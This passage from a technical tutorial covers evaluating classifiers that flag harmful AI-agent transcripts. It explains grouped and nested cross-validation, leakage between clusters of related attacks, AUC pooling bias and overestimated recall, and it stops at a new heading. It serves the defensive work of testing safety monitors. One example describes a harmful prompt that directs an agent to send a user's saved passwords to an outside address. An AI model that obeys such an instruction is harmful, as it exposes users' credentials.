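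For the third step, a simple way to measure text overlap is to list every run of five consecutive words in each transcript, then divide the number of distinct runs that two transcripts share by the number that appear in either. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. This finds copies and light edits but misses paraphrases. Embeddings can find paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two unrelated attacks on the same subject may also get similar embeddings, so links found this way need more checking.

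#### One loose link

If the developer has lost the records of where the three transcripts in cluster F and the two in cluster G came from, the only evidence left is the text overlap.

| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 0.82 |
| G1 and G2 | 0.78 |
| F2 and F3 | 0.74 |
| F1 and F3 | 0.55 |
| F3 and G1 | 0.46 |
| The other five pairs | below 0.15 |

The clusters depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Resulting clusters |
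|---|---|
| 0.40 | F1, F2, F3, G1, G2 together |
| 0.60 | F1, F2, F3 together; G1, G2 together |
| 0.75 | F1, F2 together; F3 alone; G1, G2 together |
| 0.80 | F1, F2 together; F3, G1 and G2 each alone |

At a threshold of 0.60, F1 and F3 have no direct link, but both link to F2, so the merging step correctly groups all three. At 0.40, the same step joins two unrelated attacks. The link between F3 and G1 puts F1 and G2 in one cluster, although they share almost no text. The developer reads F3 and G1 and finds that the overlap is a long list of tool descriptions that the same agent software inserted into both. Deleting such standard text before comparing fixes the problem. If the shared passage had been the attacker's own instructions, the link would have been correct and the threshold of 0.60 too high.

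*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) similarly forms folds for data on related species by hierarchical clustering of the evolutionary distances between them. Some versions of hierarchical clustering merge two groups only when their members are similar on average. This makes a single weak link less likely to merge two groups, but it can also leave two near-duplicates in different groups.

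#### The cost of a wrong threshold

If the threshold is too high, it splits real clusters and the leakage returns. Suppose it divides cluster B, the 12 wordings of one template, into four groups of three. With five folds, when one of these groups is being tested, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data, the same as for a cluster of four transcripts under random folds. The grouping therefore barely reduces leakage for cluster B, and the developer believes there are 15 independent clusters when there are 12.

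A threshold that is too low might merge clusters A and B into one cluster of 32 transcripts. Holding out that cluster leaves only 28 harmful transcripts for training, compared with 40 when the developer holds out A alone. The measured recall will then probably underestimate the recall of the final classifier, which will train on all 60.

Failing to link related transcripts is the more dangerous mistake because it raises the score without any visible sign of error. It therefore makes sense to start with a fairly low similarity threshold and remove bad links by hand. Sixty transcripts make 1,770 pairs, but most are obviously related or obviously unrelated, so one person can read the doubtful ones. Repeating the evaluation at several thresholds also helps. If recall barely changes, the exact threshold doesn't matter much. If recall drops when two clusters merge, reading the linked pairs will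 usually show whether the merger removed leakage or just useful training data.

### Nested and crossed clusters

Clusters can sit inside larger clusters. One incident may involve three attack templates, each in several wordings. Holding out one template leaves the other two in training, along with the file names and user accounts they share with it. Holding out the whole incident removes all of these from training. A team should therefore group by incident if it expects new incidents, but it can group by template if it expects new templates within a continuing incident.

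When the right level of grouping isn't obvious, a developer can try several. Roberts and colleagues did this with a model of where 43 elk spent their time, based on satellite tracking. With random folds, in which every animal appeared in both training and test, the model looked outstanding. Performance was notably lower when they held out whole animals. It fell no further when they also made sure that animals in different folds had separate home ranges, so they concluded that the individual animal was the independent unit. With only 12 harmful clusters, scores are noisy enough to hide a real drop, so a safety team that sees no further drop should treat it as weaker evidence.

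Crossed factors are harder to handle. Suppose testers run five tasks on each of four models and keep one harmful transcript from each combination, for a total of 20.

| What the developer holds out | Test | Training | Discarded | What the training set still shares with the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 4 | 16 | 0 | All four models |
| One model | 5 | 15 | 0 | All five tasks |
| One task and one model | 1 | 12 | 7 | Neither the task nor the model |

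Holding out a task estimates performance on new tasks with familiar models. The classifier may still rely on one model's turns of phrase, which will disappear when the company replaces that model. Holding out a model tests the classifier on a new model, but it may still rely on details of familiar tasks. To estimate performance on a new task and a new model together, the developer has to test on one combination at a time, exclude from training every other transcript that shares its task or model, and repeat this for all 20 combinations. Each classifier then trains on 12 transcripts instead of 20, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to leakage.

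When every model has attempted every task, linking transcripts that share a task or a model puts them all in one connected component, and holding that out leaves nothing to train on. The developer has to choose the factor most likely to change in deployment, group by it, and state that the other stayed the same between training and test.

### Benign examples need grouping too

Benign traffic is also clustered. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 benign transcripts come from a job that one customer runs every night. With random folds, the classifier always trains on hundreds of them before scoring the rest, so it learns that they are harmless. The resulting false-positive rate is a fair estimate for next week's traffic if the same customers come back, but it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new customer. If a new customer brought an unfamiliar job of the same size and the classifier flagged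 all of it, the 200 false alarms in the original table would become 800, and the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 4%. A developer who cares about new customers should hold out whole customers.

Some benign examples belong in the same cluster as a harmful one. A benign twin is a harmless prompt that closely matches a harmful one, often written to test whether the classifier reacts to wording alone. For example, a harmful prompt might tell an agent to send a user's saved passwords to an outside address, while its twin uses otherwise the same wording to request that meeting notes be sent to a colleague. If the harmful prompt is in the training set and the twin is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the wording will raise a false alarm. If the split is reversed, the classifier may miss the harmful prompt.

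Splitting twins between the training and test sets can therefore make the score too low, while splitting siblings with the same label makes it too high. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel. If both twins are in training, the classifier can learn the difference between them. If both are in the test set, the score shows whether the classifier can tell apart a pair it has never seen.

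Searching for near-duplicates across the two classes can also uncover attacks that nobody noticed, because most of the benign transcripts in the constructed dataset are only presumed benign. The developer should read any benign transcript that closely resembles a harmful one before deciding that it is a twin.

### The dispute over grouping

Grouping has critics, and the most direct debate about it concerned medical data. Saeb and colleagues found evidence for grouping by person. They used phone recordings from 30 people to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. With data from only two people, the error rate was 2% when they split the records at random and 27% when they trained on one person and tested on the other. With all 30 people, the error under a split by person fell to between 7% and 9%, while the random split still gave about 2%. In simulated data, where they could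 measure the true error on new people, splitting by person gave a much closer estimate of that error. They also reviewed 62 published studies and found that 28 had split by record. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the argument that followed, with separate contributions from two reviewers and from Saeb's team. Max Little, one of the reviewers, proposed a different model of the data, in which each record arises by picking a person at random from a group and then taking a measurement typical of that person. Under this model, the records cluster by person but are independent and come from the same overall distribution, so a random split is valid. Splitting by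 person creates a new problem, because the training and test sets contain different people and so have different distributions. In one real dataset, Little found that people did differ in this way, but that successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

His reasoning is sound if future records will come from the same group of people. But a diagnosis is for someone outside that group, so the independent unit is the person, as with the brain recordings in the first section. The low correlation between successive records is consistent with this, because it measures only how records vary around a person's own average, not how those averages differ between people. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed with Saeb and colleagues that when the goal is to predict for new people, all of a person's data should be on one side of the split.

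A new incident corresponds to a new patient, so most safety teams should group examples by incident. Little correctly points out that grouping reveals a classifier's reliance on identity but doesn't remove it. Grouping also can't reveal a misleading clue that all the clusters share. In his example, every healthy person in a dataset is younger than every patient, so a classifier can succeed by detecting age, and splitting by person won't expose this. Similarly, if every harmful transcript involved a web browser and few benign ones did, a classifier that detected browsers would score well on every held-out cluster.

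Little recommends running both kinds of split and treating a large gap as a sign that the classifier recognises individuals. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study with three samples from each of 24 minipigs, follows this practice, treating the score from random splits as an overestimate and the score from splits by animal as an underestimate. The true score may not lie between them, however, because a clue like the browser can make both scores too high.

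Simulations in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) help explain why researchers disagree about how much ordinary cross-validation underestimates error on clustered data. Labels varied within clusters in these simulations. When the features also varied freely within each cluster, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error only slightly with 10 clusters and not noticeably with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, the underestimate was often considerable. Harmful clusters usually have constant labels as well as constant features, so a safety team should expect a large underestimate.

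#### Blocks on a map

Ecologists have had a similar dispute about maps, where nearby places resemble one another. Roberts and colleagues argue for holding out whole blocks of territory. In their simulations of a species' abundance across 100 landscapes, random folds gave error estimates that were much too low, while blocks came close to the true error. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, found nearly the reverse. They predicted forest biomass across part of the Amazon basin from 500 sampled locations, chose the locations in three different ways, and repeated each 500 times. Random folds were nearly unbiased when the locations were spread over the whole area but underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two methods that kept test points far from training points overestimated the error in every case.

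Roberts and colleagues defined the true error as the error on the other 99 landscapes, whereas Wadoux and colleagues defined it as the error over the rest of the same map, much of which lay close to a sampled location. Each method estimated the true error well when its held-out data resembled the data used to define that error.

Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid cross-validation and test on a fresh random sample of the places the map covers. This gives an unbiased estimate even if some test points lie next to training points. A safety team can estimate the false-positive rate the same way, by sampling ordinary traffic, but random sampling is rarely practical for recall. If ten transcripts in a million are harmful, the team would have to label about six million to find 60.

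In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) offer a way to choose between the two kinds of split. They measure how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then choose folds so that held-out points are about as far from their own nearest training points. When they repeated the Amazon experiment with more sampling patterns, random folds matched those distances only where the samples were randomly spread. Large blocks put test points too far from the training points, except when the model had to predict an entirely new region.

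The developer can run a rough version of this check on harmful examples by taking the first transcript to arrive from each cluster and measuring its similarity to the closest harmful transcript already collected. If new clusters were usually more similar to earlier ones than held-out clusters are to the training set, the grouping is too strict. Twelve clusters provide only 11 comparisons, which is enough to detect a large mismatch but not to fine-tune the folds.

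### When grouping is too pessimistic

A grouped score will be too low if the developer has merged unrelated clusters, or if one cluster contains so much of the data that training without it is unrealistic. It will also be too low if many future attacks come from clusters already in the training data. The classifier from the previous section has a recall of 0.95 on attacks from those clusters and 0.50 on attacks from new ones. If 40% of future attacks come from known clusters, its overall recall will be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68, well above the grouped cross-validation score of 0.50.

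Reporting the two recalls separately is better than choosing a split that blends them, because the share of repeats can change. Once the classifier blocks known attacks, people have less reason to reuse them. If repeats fell to 10% of attacks, overall recall would fall to about 0.55 with no change in the classifier.

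## Dividing the data into folds and a sealed test set

Once every harmful transcript has been assigned to a cluster, the developer can build folds that keep each cluster whole. Grouped K-fold cross-validation adds almost no computing time, because it trains as many classifiers as the ordinary kind. However, a dozen clusters of unequal size don't divide evenly into folds.

### Building the folds

A simple rule for filling the folds works well enough in most cases.

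1. Sort the clusters from largest to smallest.
2. Put the largest cluster in the first fold.
3. Put each later cluster in whichever fold holds the fewest transcripts so far, choosing the lower-numbered fold if there is a tie.
4. Train and score as in ordinary K-fold cross-validation.

With five folds, clusters A to E of the constructed dataset each start a fold, and the other seven clusters go into the three folds with the fewest harmful transcripts. The folds then hold 20, 12, 10, 9 and 9 harmful transcripts. The rule puts clusters F and G in different folds, but the developer judged them unrelated only after reading a pair of similar transcripts. Swapping F with H by hand is worthwhile because it puts F and G in the same fold, so nothing leaks between them if that judgement was wrong.

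| Fold | Clusters | Harmful transcripts tested | Harmful transcripts in training | Clusters in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| 2 | B | 12 | 48 | 11 |
| 3 | C, J, L | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 4 | D, F, G | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 | E, H, I, K | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 52 | 8 |

The classifier that scores cluster A trains on 40 harmful transcripts, compared with 48 under random folds and 60 for the final classifier. Any grouped division has this problem, because A makes up a third of the harmful data and has to stay in one fold. The measured recall on A may therefore be too low.

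The number of clusters in the training data also matters. The classifier for fold 5 trains on 52 harmful transcripts, but they come from only eight clusters, so they cover fewer kinds of attack than the training data for any other fold. In the hate-speech experiments, training on more authors helped even with fewer than half as many tweets. If the same is true of attacks, fold 5 has the more pessimistic score.

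The benign transcripts go in after the harmful ones, about 4,000 to a fold. Each customer's transcripts stay together if the classifier has to handle new customers, and a benign twin goes in the same fold as its harmful partner. The harmful transcripts go in first because software that applies the rule to all 20,060 transcripts at once balances the total size of the folds and puts the harmful clusters wherever there is room. A fold that was 40 transcripts short could receive A, B and C together, which would leave 20 harmful transcripts for training.

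Stratified grouped K-fold avoids this by placing each cluster in the fold that keeps the proportion of harmful examples as equal as possible across folds. It can't make the proportions equal here, because the fold with cluster A will always have at least 20 harmful transcripts and the average is 12. Baygin and colleagues advise keeping groups whole even when that leaves the classes unbalanced. Splitting a cluster would make the estimate wrong, which is worse than the added noise from unbalanced folds.

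### Leaving out one cluster at a time, and repeating the split

Leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation gives every harmful cluster its own fold, so each classifier trains on 11 clusters, one fewer than the final classifier will have. This takes 12 training runs instead of five, which is trivial for a probe but may be too much for a large model that takes a day to train.

| Method | Training runs | Runs for the constructed dataset | Harmful clusters in each training set |
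|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped five-fold, stratified or not | K | 5 | 8 to 11 |
| Leave-one-cluster-out | Number of clusters | 12 | 11 |
| Ten rounds of grouped five-fold | Rounds × K | 50 | Varies with the random assignment |
| Ten random grouped hold-outs, three clusters each | Number of hold-outs | 10 | 9 |

More training runs don't guarantee a more reliable estimate. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 small datasets of 80 independent examples and compared leaving out one example at a time with ten-fold cross-validation. For a stable linear classifier, leaving out single examples made the estimated accuracy vary slightly less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points against 6.0. For a decision tree, which can change completely when one training example changes, it made the estimate vary more, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points against 7.5. Those examples had no clusters,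 but the result suggests that leave-one-cluster-out suits a simple probe better than an unstable learner.

Random grouped hold-outs are a poor choice with so few clusters. There are 220 ways to choose three clusters out of 12, and the resulting test sets contain between three and 40 harmful transcripts. Repeating grouped K-fold with new random assignments is better, because every round tests every cluster once.

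The repeats can show how much recall on one cluster depends on which other clusters were in the training set, though they can't add clusters. If the classifier catches cluster C only in rounds where cluster D was in the training set, the two may be related, and the developer should check the grouping again.

Hornung and colleagues used ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation in the simulations described earlier. They generated a numerical outcome from three of five features plus noise. In most settings, each cluster also had its own random shift in the outcome, its own random effect for one feature, or both. Ordinary cross-validation was most misleading when a feature was constant within each cluster. A flexible model can use such a feature to identify the cluster and predict its shift. Changing the strength of the signal made little difference. They measured squared error on a numerical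 outcome, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to recall.

### Cross-validation on everything, or a sealed test set

The developer could also set some clusters aside before development starts and use them only once, for a final decision stated in advance. With this sealed test set, the developer evaluates the finished classifier, whereas cross-validation evaluates only the training procedure.

Hornung and colleagues expect a finished classifier and the procedure that trained it to have similar error rates, but ordinary mistakes can make the classifier worse. Somebody may have loaded activations from the wrong layer in the last training run or deployed an old threshold, and cross-validation can't detect either mistake.

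A sealed test set takes up a large share of the data when clusters are scarce. Sealing four of the 12 clusters leaves eight for training, and four clusters can support only a weak claim about recall. If the developer deploys the classifier that passed the test, it will never have trained on the four sealed clusters of known attacks. Retraining it on all 12 clusters will probably improve it, but as Baygin and colleagues point out, nobody has independently tested the retrained version.

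Treating the two classes differently avoids most of this problem. Benign transcripts are plentiful, so the developer can draw another 4,000 from ordinary traffic, seal them, and measure the false-positive rate of the exact classifier that will go into service. At a rate of 1%, about 40 of them would raise an alarm. To estimate recall, the developer can cross-validate on all 12 harmful clusters and then train the final classifier on all of them. Scoring that classifier on its own training transcripts can also reveal gross faults, because a low score means that something went wrong in the final training run. This check doesn't measure how well the classifier detects new attacks.

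Incidents that occur after the classifier is frozen can form a sealed test set without reducing the training data. They count only if someone found them without the classifier's help, for example through a user's complaint or an outside investigation. If the classifier's own alarms were the only source of new incidents, its recall on them would be 100% by construction.

Sealing harmful clusters in a test set is worthwhile when there are enough to spare, or when a release decision depends on the result and people have already adjusted the classifier many times in response to its cross-validation scores. Baygin and colleagues suggest repeated five-fold cross-validation or leaving out one group at a time for fewer than 100 independent units, and a single locked test set for more than about 10,000. These thresholds are rough, but 12 clusters is far below even the lower one, so cross-validation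 on all the data is the better default, with an inner round of cross-validation if the developer also has to choose settings.

### Scores from different folds are not on the same scale

Five-fold cross-validation produces five classifiers, and a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. If the developer pools all the scores to compute a single AUC, most of the comparisons pair a harmful transcript scored by one classifier with a benign transcript scored by another.

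*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows how badly leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold contains a single example, can go wrong. For example, a dataset might have 10 harmful and 10 benign examples, and a classifier might ignore its input and output the share of harmful examples in its training set.

1. When the held-out example is harmful, the training set has 9 harmful and 10 benign examples, so the output is 9/19, or 0.474.
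2. When the held-out example is benign, the training set has 10 harmful and 9 benign examples, so the output is 10/19, or 0.526.
3. Every harmful example therefore scores below every benign one, and the AUC is 0.

A classifier that ignores its input should have an AUC of 0.5. If it output the negative of the same share, its AUC would be 1, again without learning anything.

Real classifiers use their input, but when that input is barely predictive, they tend to output something close to the average training label. On random data, where no method can do better than 0.5, Austin and colleagues found an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests. On 49 real datasets, each reduced to 50 examples, correcting the bias raised the median AUC for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The same correction raised the AUCs of four classifiers from published medical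 research by only 0.005 to 0.021. The bias is therefore largest for weak classifiers, including the early versions that a developer has to choose between.

Pooling also distorts the choice of how strongly to regularize a model, that is, how large a penalty to use to keep it simple. A heavily regularized model's predictions stay closer to the average label, so pooling makes the model look worse than it is. In one of the medical datasets, leave-one-out cross-validation favoured much weaker regularization than the corrected method did. This error is harmful when data are scarce, because a simple model is then often the safest choice.

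The bias shrinks as ordinary random folds get larger, but it doesn't necessarily shrink when clusters are unequal. In the five grouped folds above, harmful transcripts make up 0.25% of the training data when fold 1 is held out and 0.32% when fold 5 is. The classifier that outputs only this share therefore gives its lowest score to cluster A and its highest to the eight harmful transcripts in fold 5.

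| Fold | Harmful transcripts | Chance that one outscores a random benign transcript, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9 |

The pooled AUC is 0.41, the average of the last column weighted by the number of harmful transcripts. Within any single fold, all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, as it should be.

There are several ways to prevent the bias.

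- Compute the AUC separately in each fold and average the results. Every comparison is then between two scores from the same classifier. With 4,000 benign transcripts in each fold, there are plenty of comparisons to make.
- Hold out one harmful and one benign example together, record which scores higher, and repeat this for every possible pair. This is leave-pair-out cross-validation. In the example with 20 examples, it takes 100 training runs, each on nine examples of either class, and the classifier that ignores its input gets the correct 0.5. The constructed dataset has 1.2 million pairs, so a developer would instead hold out one harmful cluster with a batch of benign transcripts.
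- Keep the proportion of harmful examples the same in every training set. Austin and colleagues do this in leave-one-out cross-validation by removing one random training example of the opposite class to the held-out one. In the grouped folds, the developer could train with 300 benign transcripts for each harmful one, which means 12,000 for fold 1 and 15,600 for fold 5. This discards only benign transcripts.
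- Fix the total weight of each class, for instance by having harmful and benign examples each contribute half of the training loss in every fold. A fixed weight per example would not work, because the total would still vary with the number of harmful examples.

Equal proportions or weights remove only one cause of the mismatch. Scores from five classifiers trained on different clusters may still be on different scales, so computing AUC within folds is the safest of these remedies. Baygin and colleagues recommend a pooled curve because it is more transparent, but they don't account for this bias in that argument, and the figure of 0.41 is a good reason not to pool scores for AUC. Pooling the flags is less of a problem if each classifier's threshold was set using its own training data.

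Rescaling each classifier's scores by its average score on the training data, to put them all on one scale, makes the problem worse. Austin and colleagues found that this gave a nearest-neighbour classifier an AUC above 0.8 on random data when one class was rare. That classifier outputs only 0 or 1, so many examples are tied. The training average is slightly lower whenever the held-out example is harmful, so subtracting it ranks each harmful example above the harmless ones it was tied with.

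### Counting transcripts and counting clusters

The recall defined so far weights every transcript equally. Cluster-weighted recall averages the recall on each cluster, so every cluster counts equally regardless of size. If a classifier catches everything in clusters A and B and nothing else, its recall is 53% (32 of 60 transcripts), but its cluster-weighted recall is only 17% (two of 12 clusters). Averaging recall over the five folds gives 40%, because A and B each fill one fold. This average isn't a useful measure, since it depends on how the developer arranged the folds.

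Baygin and colleagues point out that the weighted and unweighted figures measure different things. Transcript-weighted recall estimates the chance of catching a random harmful transcript, if future clusters vary in size as the existing ones do. Cluster-weighted recall estimates how well the classifier will do on a typical new incident. A safety team usually cares more about the second, because a cluster's size often reflects how long someone kept logging or how many samples a tester drew. The exception is when larger incidents do more harm.

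Cluster-weighted recall also has a weakness, because a third of the average depends on clusters I to L, which contain one transcript each and can only score 0 or 1. No single number is adequate, so a developer should always publish the results for each cluster. The table below shows an invented result from the grouped folds.

| Cluster | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
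| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful transcripts | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caught | 18 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier catches 43 of the 60 transcripts, or 72%, and its cluster-weighted recall is 55%. It raises at least one alarm in eight of the 12 clusters, which is the figure to use if a single alarm is enough to start an investigation. The developer can also use the table to decide what to read next. The classifier missed all four transcripts in cluster E and caught only two of the eight runs of the task in cluster C, so those two clusters differ in some way from the rest of the data.

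An average can hide this kind of variation even when the groups are all the same size. In one of the teaching examples by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier averages 76.7% accuracy across three medical centres, each left out of training in turn, but its accuracy is 89% at one centre and 61% at another.

### Steps to repeat inside each fold

Keeping clusters whole doesn't help if the developer has already used the whole dataset to prepare the classifier. Any step that learns something from the data has to start again in each fold, using only that fold's training part. For a classifier of dangerous behaviour, these steps usually include:

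- estimating the averages and ranges used to rescale activations or other features, and filling in missing values;
- building a vocabulary for a classifier that counts words;
- choosing which features, or which layer of the model, the probe will use;
- copying, paraphrasing or otherwise multiplying the harmful examples;
- choosing the example transcripts to include in the prompt, if the classifier is itself a language model;
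- setting class weights from the number of examples in each class;
- deciding when to stop training;
- converting scores into probabilities, and setting the threshold.

Steps that learn nothing from the dataset can be done once, before the split. A probe's developer can compute the activations for all 20,060 transcripts in advance, because the underlying language model stays the same. Fine-tuning that model on the harmful transcripts puts information about them into its activations, so the fine-tuning also has to be repeated in each fold.

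Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured their effects on 2,047 public tabular datasets. For each dataset, the study compared the AUC from a correct five-fold evaluation with the AUC from one containing a single deliberate mistake.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC | Rise with only 50 rows of data |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or similar preparation on all the data | Under 0.005 | 0.005 |
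| Stopping training according to the test score | 0.008 | |
| Choosing features on all the data, when there are many features for the number of rows | 0.018 | |
| Replacing each category with its average label, computed on all the data | 0.021 | |
| Keeping the best of ten configurations on the test data | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| Copying examples of the rarer class before splitting | 0.069 with 2,000 rows | 0.247 |

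Rescaling, the mistake that textbooks warn about most, made almost no difference. The large effects came from selecting by test score and from letting copies of one example fall on both sides of the split. Part of the rise for the best of ten configurations is legitimate, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that this part is small for datasets of a couple of thousand rows and accounts for most of the rise for datasets of more than 5,000 rows. The figure for random seeds depends on the learner. In a second experiment it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

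The constructed dataset has 20,060 rows, but only 60 are harmful and those come from 12 clusters, so the figures for 50 rows are probably the better guide. The mistakes may also rank differently for text. Nearly all of Roth's datasets are tabular with independent rows, and Roth tested the effect of splitting groups on only one dataset, where it raised the AUC by 0.01. That small increase is weak evidence about harmful clusters, because Fomin and others found much larger gaps on prompts.

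Baygin and colleagues give examples with much larger effects. They invented the results for teaching, so the table illustrates how each mistake works but isn't evidence of how large its effect usually is.

| Mistake | Accuracy with the mistake | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features on all the data, with random labels | 93.3% | 51.7% |
| Splitting each person's brain recordings between training and test | 97.0% | 71.0% |
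| Separating the two eyes of one patient | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Mixing three medical centres, for a claim about new centres | 93.0% | 76.7% |
| Rescaling all the data before splitting | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| Choosing among 50 versions by their test score | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The first row is an invented case with 60 randomly labelled examples and 10,000 noise features. The best of these features will have a correlation of around 0.5 with the labels by chance. If the developer picks the best features before splitting the data, the choice already depends on the test labels, and cross-validating the classifier afterwards can't undo that. Roth found that this mistake caused an average rise of only 0.018, but the rise reached 0.10 in individual cases with about as many features as examples. A probe with thousands of features and 60 harmful examples is closer to the invented case than to most of Roth's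 datasets.

The two sources also seem to disagree about rescaling. In the invented example, the data come from four batches with shifted features, and the share of positives ranges from 25% to 75% across batches. Rescaling all the data together then leaks information about the test examples into training. Roth's datasets mostly lack this structure, but a safety team's data may well have it, because the harmful transcripts often come from testers and the benign ones from ordinary traffic. Rescaling inside each fold takes almost no extra work, so there is no reason to risk the leak.

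A developer can test the whole pipeline for leaks of this kind by replacing the real labels with meaningless ones. One way is to leave out the harmful transcripts, label 60 random benign transcripts as harmful, and run every step again, including the choice of features and any copying. There is nothing to learn, so the AUC within folds should be close to 0.5. With so few positives, a single run can easily be off by 0.04 or more, so the developer should repeat the test with many random choices and average the results. If the average is clearly above 0.5, information about the test labels is reaching the classifier.

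## Choosing settings and thresholds without spending the test examples

Developers usually train more than one version of a classifier. For a probe, they can vary which layer of the language model it reads, how much text to average the activations over, and how strongly to penalize large weights. Each combination of settings is a configuration. Cross-validating every configuration and keeping the one with the highest score often finds a good configuration, but that score overestimates performance on new clusters, even when no cluster is split across folds.

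### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose 50 configurations all have a true recall of 0.60 on new clusters, and each catches either every example in a cluster or none. On the 12 harmful clusters of the constructed dataset, a typical configuration catches about seven. Some catch more by luck, and the developer picks the one that catches the most. If the configurations' results are independent, the expected highest score can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

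1. A single configuration catches at most 10 of the 12 clusters with probability 0.9804.
2. All 50 catch at most 10 with probability 0.9804⁵⁰, or 0.37.
3. The same calculation for the other counts shows that the winner catches 9 clusters with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.36, 11 with probability 0.52 and all 12 with probability 0.10.
4. The winner therefore catches 10.7 clusters on average, a recall of 0.89.

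The developer would expect to miss about one new attack in nine but would miss four in ten. Trying fewer configurations helps, but less than one might hope.

| Configurations tried | Expected recall of the winner on 12 clusters | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

With 60 independent clusters instead of 12, the expected winner of 50 would score about 0.74.

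Real configurations are rarely independent. Probes on neighbouring layers read similar activations and tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose all 50 configurations catch the same six clusters, miss the same three, and catch each of the remaining three with probability 0.4. Average recall is still 0.60, but chance now affects only three clusters, so the expected winning score falls to 0.75.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that this error is always optimistic, because the expected value of the highest score is at least as large as the highest expected score. With few examples and many configurations, this optimism usually outweighs the slight pessimism from training on only part of the data.

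Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on artificial datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each class. Each sample had 6,000 features that followed the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by picking the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

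### Grouped nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation treats the choice of settings as part of training and repeats it in every fold. Varma and Simon popularised the procedure, although *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to earlier work by Stone. The following example uses the five grouped folds from the previous section and 50 configurations.

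1. Set fold 1 aside, with cluster A and its 4,000 benign transcripts.
2. Train each configuration on three of the other four folds and score it on the fourth. Give each of the four folds a turn as the test part.
3. Choose the configuration with the best average score in these inner tests, and train it on all four folds.
4. Score fold 1 with the resulting classifier.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the other folds. Different folds may lead to different choices.
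6. To produce the classifier for actual use, cross-validate all 50 configurations on all five folds, choose the best, and train it on everything.

Steps 1 to 5 estimate how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of configuration, rather than how well any one configuration works. Fold 1 had no influence on the configuration that scored it, so if that configuration was chosen partly by luck, the luck doesn't inflate the result.

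This procedure requires extra training. With K folds and C configurations, Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 training runs. For the constructed dataset, steps 1 to 5 take 5 × (4 × 50 + 1) = 1,005 runs and step 6 takes 251, for a total of 1,256. Those runs take about 21 minutes for a probe that trains in a second, but more than three years for a model that trains in a day.

Nested cross-validation nearly removed the bias in Varma and Simon's experiment. For shrunken centroids, it gave an average error of 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. The excess is more likely due to the leave-one-out bias that Austin and colleagues described, since the outer loop left out one sample at a time. Varma and Simon attribute it to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but when there is nothing to learn, the true error is 50% at any sample size.

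In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used a grouped nested design to choose which layer a probe should read. The design used the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set that pairs safe questions containing alarming words with unsafe questions containing the same words. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, which made eight groups. With one group set aside, the inner loop scored every layer on each of the other seven groups in turn. To save computing time, it used a simpler classifier instead of the full probe.

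The chosen layer varied depending on which group was set aside, ranging from layer 27 to layer 45 for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Using one fixed layer for each model instead barely changed the study's main comparison.

#### Too few clusters for the inner loop

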